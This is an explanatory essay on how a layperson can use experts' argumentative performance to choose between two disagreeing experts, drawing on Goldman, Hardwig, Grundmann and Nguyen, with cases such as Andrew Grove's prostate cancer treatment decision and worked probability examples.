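# Argumentative performance as a layperson's cue for identifying the better expert

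## The layperson facing two experts who disagree

Argumentative performance is what a listener can observe of how a speaker argues: which objections she answers, what she concedes, and how quickly and fluently she replies. Social epistemologists, who study how people get knowledge from one another, discuss it as a possible cue for a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot check either one's claims. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposed that doing better in the exchange of evidence and rebuttals is a sign, though not a conclusive one, that a speaker knows more about the question.

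Andrew Grove, then chief executive of the chip maker Intel, faced such a disagreement in 1995, after a biopsy showed that he had prostate cancer. By his account in *Taking on Prostate Cancer* (Grove, 1996), a radiation oncologist in Seattle offered him a treatment in which a highly radioactive seed passes briefly through hollow tubes inserted in the gland. Grove then visited three well-known surgeons, who all opposed radiation of any kind. One warned that he would probably need a colostomy, a surgical opening for the bowel. Another objected that radiation never brings a patient's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) down to zero, as successful surgery does. Both healthy and cancerous prostate tissue release PSA, and doctors use its level in the blood as a marker for tumours. The objection puzzled Grove because radiation leaves the prostate in place, so he expected some PSA to remain.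 The conversation became heated and he never got an answer. He took the surgeons' objections back to the radiation oncologist, who went through them calmly. The oncologist had never seen a colostomy, and he guessed that the warning dated from very early cases in which doctors had given the rectum too much radiation.

The radiation oncologist had answered more objections. But he had also told Grove that he would probably have surgery in Grove's place, and when Grove asked why, he said his medical training had taught him that surgery was the gold standard. Grove did not base his decision on the exchange alone. He had been a researcher in semiconductor devices, and for weeks he had spent his nights reading medical papers and plotting their results against one another. The two treatments came out about equal in his charts, with radiation perhaps slightly ahead, and he chose radiation.

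Most patients cannot do that, and many will meet the same disagreement. Several organisations' guidelines recommend that every patient with newly diagnosed localised prostate cancer see both a urologist and a radiation oncologist before treatment, according to *The effect of selection and referral biases*, a study of how such consultations affect treatment. The two specialties often give different advice about the same patient. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013) asked Canadian specialists whether a healthy 60-year-old man whose prostate had been removed three months earlier should have radiotherapy. When the tumour was low-grade but cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue, 70% of the radiation oncologists recommended radiotherapy, compared with 21% of the urologists. Only a quarter of the invited physicians took part, so the exact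 percentages may not hold for the two professions as a whole, but radiation oncologists favoured radiotherapy more often in every version of the case.

### Choosing while remaining a novice

Goldman calls the patient's situation the novice/2-experts problem. The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust her opinions enough to use them to decide between the experts. The experts are putative, meaning that they claim expertise or others credit them with it, but she does not know whether either has it. Goldman asks whether she can have good reason to find one more credible than the other, and what that reason could be.

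She has to do this while remaining a novice. A person with enough time and talent could study the field until she was able to judge the dispute herself, but Goldman sets this option aside because he assumes that time, cost or ability will prevent it before she has to decide. Grove did study the field until he could judge for himself, or at least got partway there, so his case illustrates the problem better than it illustrates a solution.

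Goldman notes that in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. That is already hard, but choosing between two real doctors who disagree is a slightly different task. Grundmann's later chapter, *Experts*, separates the question of who is an expert at all from the question of which of two conflicting experts is better. A novice might be quite sure that neither of her doctors is a fraud and still have no idea whom to follow.

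Experts can judge one another by starting from their own views of the subject. Goldman takes this point from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who describes how scientists "calibrate" their colleagues. A chemist can compare another chemist's claims with her own beliefs about chemistry, and give him more authority the better they match. She can also rely on a third chemist's opinion of him, once she has tested that third chemist against her own beliefs. Grundmann gives two reasons why laypeople cannot do the same. They often have very few beliefs about a specialised field, and those they do have may be badly wrong, in which case agreeing with them does not make an expert more credible.

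The novice also cannot rely on a general habit of trust to choose between the experts. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whom Goldman discusses, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. If they are right, the novice has some reason to believe the surgeon and the same kind of reason to believe the radiation oncologist, but she cannot believe both. Any reason to favor one has to come from something she learns about the two of them or about what other people think.

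To argue that the layperson could learn something of the kind, Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no opinion about what happened, but she can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. These facts bear on who is more credible, and she can establish them without first knowing who committed the crime. It is much less obvious what would correspond to presence and eyesight in a dispute over medicine or physics.

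### What an expert has that others lack

Goldman considers only cognitive experts, people who know things, and leaves aside skilled performers such as violinists and billiards players. He defines cognitive expertise by its link to truth. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because the majority may be badly wrong, an expert must also know a substantial body of truths, though Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. Finally, an expert needs the skill to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. Reputation is not part of the definition, so someone whom everybody considers an expert may meet none of these conditions.

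Goldman's first formulation says that an expert has more true beliefs and/or fewer false beliefs about a subject than most people, and Grundmann objects to the "and/or". If having fewer false beliefs is enough, then a person who suspends judgement on nearly everything qualifies as an expert. If an expert needs both, then a specialist in a subject that most people never think about may fail to qualify, because she holds so many beliefs that some are bound to be wrong. Grundmann also describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers all his questions. Max can give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Goldman also requires experts to have skill, which solves part of this problem, but he lets the skill include the use of outside data banks, which is uncomfortably close to asking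 Andrew. Grundmann instead proposes that an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is reliable enough as a result.

For the novice, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because under both the expert is more likely than other people to be right, and the novice is looking for someone who is right. The definitions differ in what an argument could reveal, because a speaker shows her evidence and reasoning when she argues, but not whether her beliefs are true.

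Goldman also distinguishes primary from secondary questions, and this distinction matters more for judging experts by how they argue. Primary questions are those that researchers in a field ultimately want to answer, such as whether a treatment prolongs life. Secondary questions are about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both. Goldman concedes that there is also a weak sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the rival opinions thoroughly but may be largely wrong about the primary questions.

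An expert can know all the evidence and still get the answer wrong, as the radiotherapy survey illustrates. Lavallée and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which some patients received radiotherapy soon after surgery and others did not. In one trial, the treated patients lived longer. In another, 81% of one group and 77% of the other were alive after more than ten years, a difference small enough to be chance. A urologist and a radiation oncologist can both report these results and the standard criticisms of each trial perfectly, and so score full marks on the secondary questions. But they must still decide how much weight to give each trial and the harm of treating men who would have stayed well. Lavallée and colleagues suspect that the two specialties disagree here, with radiation oncologists impressed by the favourable trial and urologists worried about overtreatment. If the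 two doctors give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question about survival, at most one of them is right. Their command of the literature doesn't show which, because a doctor can accurately report that a trial found a benefit even if the trial was misleading.

When experts trade objections and replies in front of an audience, a good part of what they display is this secondary knowledge.

### What the novice can check

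Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to find out whether they are true. Goldman expects a large share of any expert's premises to be esoteric.

In a footnote, he further divides esoteric statements into two kinds. Some are semantically esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot assess them because she does not understand them, usually for lack of vocabulary. For nearly everyone, an example is "The tumour was Gleason 6 pT2R1", a pathologist's shorthand for the tumour's grade, its stage and the state of the surgical margin. Others are epistemically esoteric, meaning that the novice understands them but still has no way of assessing them. When the surgeon told Grove that radiation would probably leave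 him with a colostomy, Grove knew what that meant but could not tell whether it was true. An expert who speaks plainly can help the novice understand a statement, but that does not enable her to check it.

Even an exoteric premise may not help her much. Surgeons tended to argue that beyond ten years, radiation had worse results than surgery. Grove noticed that PSA tests had come into use only about ten years earlier, and concluded that neither treatment had relevant data going back any further. Any layperson can look up that date. But whether it defeats the surgeons' argument depends on how much the older ways of detecting a recurrence were worth, which is a medical question. Goldman argues more generally that novices are badly placed to judge both whether an expert's evidence is true and how strongly it supports her conclusion. The expert will naturally claim that the support is strong,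 and her opponent will commonly deny it.

An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. Predictions and repairs often let a novice learn afterwards which expert was right in this way, but a patient who has to choose a treatment this month cannot wait to find out.

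### Hardwig and blind trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) came close to saying that a layperson can only trust experts blindly. His layperson has not carried out the inquiry behind an expert's belief and is not competent to do so. She cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still thinks it rational for her to believe what the expert believes, provided she has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. He thinks she should defer because her own opinion would be cruder and less reliable.

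Hardwig gives the layperson little help in deciding whom to defer to. He says that by asking the right questions she might catch a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones. To confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can ask other experts about him, but then she depends on them instead. Hardwig does let her discount an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith, and he accepts that a ranking of experts, where one exists, can settle some disputes. When the best experts still disagree, he grants that she has no method and must suspend belief or, if she cannot, choose a side on "some admittedly nonrational basis". In a footnote he mentions the patient with conflicting medical opinions and leaves the problem unsolved, adding only that the patient should not read up on the illness and make his own diagnosis, which is roughly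 what Grove did.

The word "blind" comes from Hardwig's 1991 paper. Goldman reports that Hardwig first calls trust in experts at least partially blind and then drops the qualification. Goldman objects that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in blind trust, so the result is a kind of scepticism, even if Hardwig still allows her to have knowledge. This is a little hard on Hardwig's 1985 position, which is that deference to experts is rational, but it is fair when experts disagree, because he then leaves the layperson no rational way to choose between them.

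Hardwig and Goldman disagree less than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have evidence that an expert knows what he is talking about. He denies only that this is evidence for the truth of what the expert says, and Almassi rejects that denial in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Goldman also requires the evidence to be comparative. A novice who lacks both experts' reasons might still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's are better. Goldman claims only that this seems possible, not that she always has such reasons or that they are easy to find.

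He lists five sources she might use: the arguments the two experts present, agreement from other putative experts, appraisals of the two by people able to judge expertise (including credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, but a juror hears the arguments in court and cannot leave to collect track records. The discussion below concerns the arguments, which might help a novice either by giving her reasons to believe the conclusion itself or by showing her which expert knows more.

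## Believing an argument and believing the better arguer

A listener can accept an expert's conclusion because she finds his argument good, or because the way he argued persuades her that he knows more than his opponent. Goldman calls her justification direct when she is justified in believing the conclusion because she is justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. He imagines her saying, roughly, that she can tell for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Her justification is indirect when she infers from the expert's argumentative performance that he has more expertise than his opponent, and therefore that his conclusion is probably correct.

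A layperson's justification is direct if her inference is about the subject rather than the speaker, even if it takes more than one step. A patient might infer from a falling PSA level that his tumour has shrunk, because that would best explain the fall. His justification is direct because his inference is about the tumour. If he instead infers from his doctor's ready answers that the doctor knows the subject well, his conclusion is about the doctor, and he needs a further step from the doctor's greater expertise to the probable truth of what the doctor says.

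If the speaker turns out to be an actor reading from a script, the argument is still as good as it was for a listener who checked the premises and followed the reasoning. A listener who relied instead on the speaker's apparent mastery of the subject loses her reason for trusting him, though she might still wonder whether the script's author is an expert.

### The expert's reasons and the novice's reasons

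Goldman uses R for an expert's reasons for believing a conclusion, and R* for a novice's reasons for believing that the expert has good reasons, or better reasons than the other expert. The clinical experience of Grove's radiation oncologist was part of the oncologist's R. Grove had only heard about that experience, but he had also watched the oncologist answer the surgeons' objections, and this could serve as R*. A novice has to hear some of an expert's premises to judge how the expert argues, but Goldman notes that hearing them does not give her the expert's justification for believing them.

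Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have such reasons but denies that they are evidence for what the expert believes. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when she discovers that the expert has evidence for it. A chain of people who rely on one another must also end with somebody who has the evidence. And if another expert has opposing evidence, only the first expert's reasons, not the layperson's, count against it.

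Hardwig is right that R* adds nothing to R, but a person who lacks R can still learn something from R*. Suppose a weather forecaster looks at the radar and then picks up an umbrella. A colleague who has seen the same radar image learns nothing about the weather from the umbrella, but a visitor who hasn't seen the image now has a reason to expect rain. Her reason depends on the forecaster's, so if he misread the radar, she is misled and may have no way of finding out.

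### Why the direct route is usually closed

Goldman lists three things that a novice usually lacks, and a German dispute described by Grundmann illustrates all three. In late 2018 the German Society for Pneumology, a society of lung specialists, published a position paper on nitrogen oxides, the exhaust gases behind proposed bans on diesel cars. The society drew on an analysis of 400 scientific papers to argue that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler disagreed in a reply that 113 others signed. He wrote that the studies had confused correlation with causation, and that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would die within a few months, because they inhale a concentration a million times higher.

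A layperson following this dispute is missing most of the premises. She hears that there are 400 papers but does not know what is in them. Experts often set out their full case only in journals and at conferences, and the public gets a shortened version from the press.

She would also struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. She may know that correlation is not causation and still have no idea whether the researchers allowed for this. Hardwig admits to the same difficulty with studies of how mass media affect voters. He can understand them, but he does not know enough about research methods in social science to assess them.

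Finally, she does not know most of the defeaters, the considerations that would remove or weaken the evidence's support for a claim. Köhler's comparison with smokers is meant as a defeater. It may have a defeater of its own, since the society's claim was about elderly and ill people, and people well enough to smoke regularly may not tell us much about them. A listener could think of this reply herself, but she does not know whether it is a good one, how Köhler would answer it, or which other objections a specialist would think of.

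Any one of these gaps can leave a layperson unable to rely on an argument. For example, she may have verified five of the six premises its conclusion depends on but have no idea whether the sixth is true.

Grundmann thinks that laypeople should not decide between experts by asking which one is more convincing. He considers their impressions a poor guide because true theories often strike them as counterintuitive, though how well people judge arguments is a question for experiments. He also argues that a layperson should treat an expert as an authority and set aside her own reasons about the expert's subject. This argument has less force when two experts disagree, because she cannot defer to both and does not yet know which one deserves deference. Even if she accepts the argument, she can still use what she knows about other subjects.

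### Faults that a novice can find

A novice can notice some faults in an expert's argument without knowing the field. She can look up an exoteric premise, such as the date of an event. She can also notice when an expert contradicts himself, answers a different question from the one his opponent asked, or claims more than his evidence could show. For example, if a researcher reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice and concludes that it will cure patients, a novice can see that he has left something out even if she knows no pharmacology.

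The layperson may be wrong about any of these except the simplest facts. An expert can leave out a premise because everybody in his field accepts it, and she may mistake the omission for a gap in his reasoning. A statistician can call an effect significant and then say it is too small to matter without contradicting himself, because "significant" in statistics means roughly that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. If she doesn't know that meaning, he may seem to her to be contradicting himself.

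Hardwig allows that a layperson may raise a devastating objection to an expert's view, but he thinks only someone with the same expertise can accurately judge how strong it is. He quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who gains access to an observatory and makes an observation that contradicts established science. They say the layperson could rightly assume he had made a mistake. Grove's question about PSA was such an objection. He learned something from the surgeon's failure to answer it, but he would have needed medical knowledge to tell how much the objection damaged the surgeon's case.

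Even a real fault in an argument seldom justifies rejecting its conclusion, because people often give bad arguments for true claims. If a premise is false, the listener should stop counting that argument in the conclusion's favour and rely on the rest of her evidence. If an expert contradicts himself, at least one of his two statements is false, but she may not know which. She can reject a conclusion only when it conflicts with something she can know for herself. If a specialist concludes that the water level hasn't fallen in any well in her village, and she has watched it fall in her own, she can say that he is wrong.

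A fault can also lower a layperson's trust in the speaker, and this often matters more, because she depends on his word for everything she cannot check. How far her trust should fall depends on the fault. Getting a date wrong may have little to do with a person's competence in chemistry. Misrepresenting an opponent is worse, and a layperson who has heard both experts can sometimes catch it by remembering what the opponent said. Grundmann counts this among the signs of dishonesty that should stop a layperson from following even a real expert. He adds that the absence of such signs does not make someone likely to be an expert, since people who know very little about a subject can also be honest.

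### An exchange between two specialists

Both kinds of justification can come from the same conversation, as in this invented case. The water level in a village's wells has been falling. Marsh, a groundwater specialist, thinks a nearby quarry is the cause, and Lund, another specialist, thinks it isn't. A villager who keeps notes on the level of her own well listens to them both and afterwards checks what she can.

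| Turn | Statement | Esoteric or exoteric | What she learns directly | What she learns indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marsh says that the quarry began pumping water out of its pit in January 2019 and that the wells began to fall in March. | Exoteric | Both dates are right. The order of events fits Marsh's view but does not prove it. | Very little, since any resident could have said this. |
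| 2 | Lund says that a layer of clay separates the quarry's water from the village's. | Esoteric | Nothing about the clay, though she can see that it would answer Marsh if it were there. | Lund has a relevant reply. |
| 3 | Marsh says that drillers found gaps in the clay at two of nine sites, and that water flows through them. | The drillers' count is exoteric because their report is public. The flow is esoteric. | The count is right, but she cannot tell whether two gaps matter. | Marsh knows the local evidence and has a reply about the clay. |
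| 4 | Lund says that the quarry employs forty villagers. | Exoteric | This is true but has nothing to do with the water. | Lund has changed the subject and left the gaps unanswered. |
| 5 | Marsh says that every well will be dry within five years. | Esoteric now, exoteric in five years | Marsh has given no evidence about how fast the wells are falling, so she has claimed too much. | Marsh may exaggerate elsewhere too. |
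| 6 | Lund says that silt blocks the gaps, and that the wells fell because 2019 was a very dry year. | The silt is esoteric. The rainfall is exoteric. | Rainfall in 2019 was average, so Lund's explanation fails. She cannot judge the silt. | Lund now has a reply about the gaps, but he got an easily checked fact wrong. |
| 7 | Marsh says that the wells rose all four times the quarry stopped its pumps. | Exoteric | The quarry's log and her own notes agree with this. It is good evidence for Marsh's conclusion. | Marsh knows which observations would help to settle the question. |
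| 8 | Lund says that all four stops fell on public holidays, when the local dairy also stops drawing water. | Exoteric | This is true, and the dairy could explain the rises equally well. | Lund noticed another explanation that the villager had missed. |

After the seventh turn, the villager has some direct justification for believing Marsh. She has checked the pump log against her own notes, and she needs no training to see why four rises after four stops point to the quarry. Lund then weakens this justification with a fact about the dairy that the villager could have looked up at any time but had not thought to connect with the wells. If nobody had spoken for the other side, she would have gone home more confident than she should have been. There may also be objections that neither specialist mentioned and that she would not understand.

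Lund's mistake about the rainfall removes a rival explanation for the fall in the wells, which gives her a little direct support for Marsh. It also lowers her trust in Lund, and so gives her less reason to believe his claim about the silt, for which she has only his word. But some of the indirect evidence favours Lund. Marsh exaggerated, and Lund, though he once changed the subject, eventually replied about the gaps and found the weakness in Marsh's best argument.

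The villager still cannot tell whether water gets through the clay, but she can ask the quarry to stop its pumps on a day when the dairy is drawing water as usual, and then check her well.

### When an explanation teaches the listener enough

A specialist can sometimes teach a listener enough to judge one step of an argument for herself. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A patient tests positive. One doctor tells her she is 95% likely to be ill, and another says the figure is about 2%. The second doctor asks her to imagine a thousand people taking the test. The one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people. So only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, which is about 2%.

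The patient is still a novice in medicine, but she can now see for herself that the second doctor is right about what the figures imply. She takes the figures themselves on trust, though both doctors accept them. A listener can therefore have direct justification for one step of an argument and rely on experts for the others.

The patient is still a novice, as Goldman requires, because a short lesson on one calculation is much less than an expert's training. But a lesson can make an esoteric statement exoteric for her, as the passing of time does in his eclipse example.

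Grundmann doubts that laypeople can recognise experts by their teaching, because listeners can be wrong about whether they have learned anything. If good teaching means giving pupils real understanding, laypeople may not be able to tell whether a teacher has done this. If it means only that pupils think they understand, then astrologers, phrenologists and alchemists have also been good teachers.

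### The feeling of understanding

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that comes with understanding something. He thinks that in daily life people treat this feeling as a signal that they have looked into a matter for long enough, while confusion keeps them looking. Someone who can produce the feeling in others may therefore get them to stop before they find the flaws in what they were told.

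Nguyen presents the idea that a feeling of clarity ends people's inquiries as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He supports it partly with research on how easily people process ideas, which found that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is familiar or in a font that is easier to read. This is evidence that ease affects belief, but it falls well short of showing that a feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring into important questions.

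His account of how someone could fake understanding starts from what real understanding allows people to do: see how facts fit together, explain new cases, and tell others about them. A manipulator can imitate this with a few simple categories that seem to explain everything. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher because his categories don't have to fit the facts.

Köhler's comparison with smokers may produce this feeling, whether or not he intended it to. It is short, uses something everybody knows about, and seems to settle the matter at once. A viewer might sincerely say she can see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion, and so believe she has direct justification. But she has not checked the figure for the concentration in cigarette smoke, and she does not know whether smokers are a fair comparison. According to Grundmann, the overwhelming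 majority of scientific experts held the opposite view.

The calculation about the test may feel equally clear, but the patient can try it on a new case before the doctor gives her the answer. If one person in ten had the disease, 100 of the thousand would be ill and 45 healthy people would test positive, so the chance that she was ill would rise to about 69%. The viewer has no similar way to test what she has learned about nitrogen oxides. Nguyen makes a similar point about whole fields. People soon find out that a theory of bridge-building is wrong if their bridges keep falling down, but laypeople have no such test for many moral, social and scientific claims.

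Nguyen recommends that people become suspicious of ideas that seem too effortless, as many have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious. He advises investigating such ideas more rather than rejecting them, since disbelieving whatever is clear would penalise good teachers. The patient can follow this advice by doing the calculation again.

Clarity can also mislead a listener about who the expert is, because, as Nguyen notes, non-experts tend to trust people who can explain how things connect. At a university where he once worked, departments had to report students' test scores under official headings such as "Critical Thinking". Staff who were willing to use these terms could justify their courses quickly, in words that administrators already knew how to use. Nguyen expects such justifications to impress outsiders most, since they are out of touch with education's subtler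 aims. An outsider who heard two lecturers disagree about a course might favour the one who used the official terms.

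## From winning the exchange to knowing more

Suppose that two putative experts, Reyes and Holt, debate a question in their field before a listener who cannot check their evidence. Whenever Holt offers evidence for his conclusion, Reyes offers an apparent rebuttal, and Holt never manages to rebut any of Reyes's evidence. Goldman uses a case like this, with letters in place of names, to explain what he means by dialectical superiority, which is doing better in the exchange of evidence and rebuttals. He adds that he does not mean merely greater debating skill. From Reyes's dialectical superiority the listener can infer that he is probably right, in these steps:

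1. Reyes rebuts all of Holt's evidence, and Holt rebuts none of Reyes's.
2. The best explanation is that Reyes has more information about the field, or a better method of using it, or both.
3. So Reyes probably has greater expertise on the question.
4. The expert with greater expertise is more likely to hold the true conclusion.
5. So Reyes's conclusion is probably true.

Goldman calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator of expertise, so the listener may follow every step of the argument correctly and still believe the wrong expert. But the listener only needs a reason to give one expert more credence than the other, so the argument would succeed even if it only raised her confidence that the better debater is the better expert from 50% to 55%.

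### Recognising a rebuttal

The first step is supposed to be observable, but the listener can observe only that Reyes's replies look like rebuttals. Goldman calls such replies "ostensible" rebuttals because she cannot tell whether they are true. She can still ask whether a reply is about Holt's evidence and whether it would weaken that evidence if true. The villager in the quarry dispute could do this when Lund said a layer of clay separated the two bodies of water.

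In a more technical dispute, the listener may not be able to do even that. Suppose Holt cites a trial in which patients who took a drug lived longer, and Reyes replies that the hazards in the trial were not proportional. He means that the ratio between the two groups' death rates changed during the trial. This can make a single summary figure misleading, but the patients who took the drug may still have lived longer. A statistician might consider the objection minor, but the listener may think it is a refutation because Reyes is criticizing the right trial in words she does not know.

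She can also overrate a reply that she understands. When Grove's radiation oncologist said that he had never seen a colostomy, the value of this answer depended on how many patients he had treated. If one patient in fifty needed a colostomy, a doctor who had treated thirty patients would have about a 55% chance of never having seen one. Grove could have asked how many patients the oncologist had treated and needed only arithmetic to use the answer.

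Holt's failure to reply is ambiguous too. He may have no answer, think the point too weak to deserve one, or have run out of time. He may also have kept quiet because Reyes's evidence was sound. True conclusions often have some real evidence against them, and an honest expert will grant it and argue that other evidence outweighs it. A listener who only counts rebuttals will mark that expert down and reward an opponent who disputes everything. She will also tend to favour whoever speaks last. In the quarry dispute, Marsh didn't answer Lund's point about the dairy, but had no further turn in which to do so.

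People seem to pay attention to the form of an argument. *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review of psychological findings on how people follow arguments in conversation, concludes that their judgments of an arguer's burden depend on the structure of the conversation as well as the content of the claims. Goldman's listener needs this ability because form is most of what she can judge. But it could also lead her to credit a reply that has only the right form.

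### The inference in numbers

The strength of the inference depends on how much more often one-sided exchanges happen when the winner is the better expert than when the winner is not. This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Goldman uses such ratios to work out how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's opinion, and the same method works for debates.

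The numbers in this example are invented. Before the debate, the listener thinks Reyes and Holt are equally likely to be the better expert. The probability of a one-sided exchange in Reyes's favour is 0.30 if he is the better expert and 0.10 if Holt is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3. After hearing such an exchange, she multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3 and gets odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75 that Reyes is the better expert.

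To get from expertise to truth, she needs to know how often the better expert is right. Assume that exactly one of the two conclusions is true and that the better expert holds it 80% of the time. The probability that Reyes is right is then

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65.

The second product covers the cases in which Reyes is the lesser expert but happens to be right anyway. The calculation is easier to follow with 200 imaginary debates:

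| | Reyes is the better expert | Holt is the better expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Debates that Reyes wins one-sidedly | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| One-sided wins in which Reyes is right | 24 | 2 | 26 |

Reyes is the better expert in 30 of the 40 debates that he wins one-sidedly, and he is right in 26 of them.

The debate raises the listener's confidence that Reyes is the better expert from 50% to 75%, but it raises her confidence in his conclusion only from 50% to 65%. The second gain is smaller because the better expert is sometimes wrong. Even if she were certain that Reyes was the better expert, she could be only 80% confident in his conclusion. A 50-point gain in confidence about his expertise would therefore produce a 30-point gain in confidence about his conclusion, or three-fifths as much. The same fraction applies to smaller gains, so the 25-point gain from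 the debate produces a 15-point gain. The fraction would be one if better experts were always right and zero if they were right only half the time.

Her starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Suppose that credentials and track records had already made her 90% sure that Holt was the better expert. The same debate would raise the odds that Reyes was the better expert from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%, and the probability that he was right would be 35%. She should still side with Holt, though less confidently than before.

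The assumption that exactly one conclusion is true suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment prolongs life. But when one expert blames a quarry for falling water levels in wells and the other blames a drought, both may be wrong. If both are wrong in one such dispute out of five, and the other numbers hold for the rest, the probability that Reyes is right falls from 65% to 52%. Holt's falls from 35% to 28%. The listener still has more reason to believe Reyes than Holt, but Reyes's conclusion is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

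### Other explanations for a one-sided exchange

Reyes might have won because he had prepared and Holt had not, because Holt was ill, or because Reyes had the easier side to defend. Goldman himself warns that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are. These possibilities all help determine the 0.10 chance that Reyes wins so clearly while knowing less than Holt.

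Calling greater expertise the "best explanation" for Reyes's success can make the other explanations seem less likely than they are. If greater expertise has a 40% chance of being the main reason, and three other explanations have a 20% chance each, then greater expertise is the best single explanation, but there is a 60% chance that the main reason is something else. The listener has to compare greater expertise with all the other explanations combined.

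A strong performance is weaker evidence of expertise when preparation could also explain it. Suppose Reyes spent a week studying Holt's papers, and Holt didn't know until that morning whom he would be debating. Reyes would then be likely to do well whether or not he was the better expert. If the probability of his doing so rose to 0.60 if he was the better expert and 0.50 if he wasn't, the likelihood ratio for the same performance would fall from 3 to 1.2, and the probability that he was the better expert would be only about 55%.

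Goldman gives an example of how a fact about a speaker can destroy a listener's reason for trusting him. A person in a parked car with her eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. She opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded and isn't facing the traffic. She has learned nothing new about the cars, but she no longer has a good reason to believe the descriptions. Facts about how two experts prepared for a debate are of the same sort. They are usually exoteric, so a listener who cannot judge arguments about hazard ratios can still ask how long each expert had to prepare.

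A layperson shouldn't treat all preparation as a substitute for expertise. An expert who has spent twenty years in a field has met most of the objections to his view and had time to think about them, which is partly why his answers are evidence of expertise. Preparation misleads her mainly when it covers the points that come up in the debate and little else.

Holt's illness is the easiest explanation to test, because the two experts can debate again. If Reyes wins the second debate just as clearly, and the two results are independent given which expert is better, the layperson can multiply the two likelihood ratios to get 9 (3 × 3). The probability that Reyes is the better expert then rises to 90%, and the probability that he is right to 74%.

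But the second result may not be independent of the first. Goldman argues that if one expert is just as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true, his agreement gives a novice no additional evidence, whether the chance of his following is 40% or 80%. A second debate can be equally uninformative. Holt will probably not be ill twice, but if Reyes won because an assistant had given him a list of Holt's arguments with a reply to each, he will still have the list at the second debate. The same problem arises within a single debate, where twelve replies from one list are much weaker evidence of expertise than twelve that Reyes worked out for himself.

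If one side is easier to defend, the listener's conclusion can become either stronger or weaker. The 65% figure assumes that once we know which expert is better, the result of the debate gives us no further evidence about who is right. This assumption fails if true conclusions are easier to defend than false ones, as they might be when there is plenty of evidence for them. Suppose that Reyes is right in 28 of the 30 one-sided wins in which he is the better expert, and in 4 of the 10 in which Holt is. He is then right in 32 of the 40, or 80%, although the chance that he is the better expert is still 75%.

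The advantage can also lie with the false conclusion. If Reyes is right in only 20 of the 30 wins and 1 of the 10, he is right in 21 of the 40, barely more than half. The listener would have learned a good deal about who knew more but almost nothing about who was right. This could happen when one expert has to establish a claim and the other only has to raise doubts about it. In the German dispute over nitrogen oxides, the lung specialists' society had to defend a conclusion drawn from 400 papers, while Köhler could pick the faults he thought most damaging. A listener who wants to use Goldman's inference should therefore consider how hard each expert's task was before deciding how much weight to give a victory.

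### When the better expert is wrong

Goldman defines expertise partly by true beliefs across a whole field, so the better expert is not necessarily more likely to be right about the listener's particular question. Holt may know less than Reyes about groundwater in general and still be right about one village, perhaps because he has worked there for ten years. Goldman allows for this when he describes the novice's task as deciding who has superior expertise or who has applied his expertise better to the question in dispute.

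When two experts disagree, a listener should also expect more mistakes than usual. Suppose that Reyes answers 90% of the yes-or-no questions in his field correctly, that Holt answers 80% correctly, and that their errors are independent. Reyes is right and Holt wrong on 18% of questions (0.90 × 0.20), while Holt is right and Reyes wrong on 8% (0.10 × 0.80). They therefore disagree on 26% of questions, and Reyes is right on about 69% of those (18/26). A listener who relied on Reyes's overall record of 90% when they disagree would be far too confident, because most of his correct answers are to questions that Holt also gets right.

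The size of the gap between the experts matters. If Holt answered only 60% of questions correctly, Reyes would be right in about 86% of their disagreements. But a debate at best shows the listener which expert is better, and it gives her a much rougher idea of how much better.

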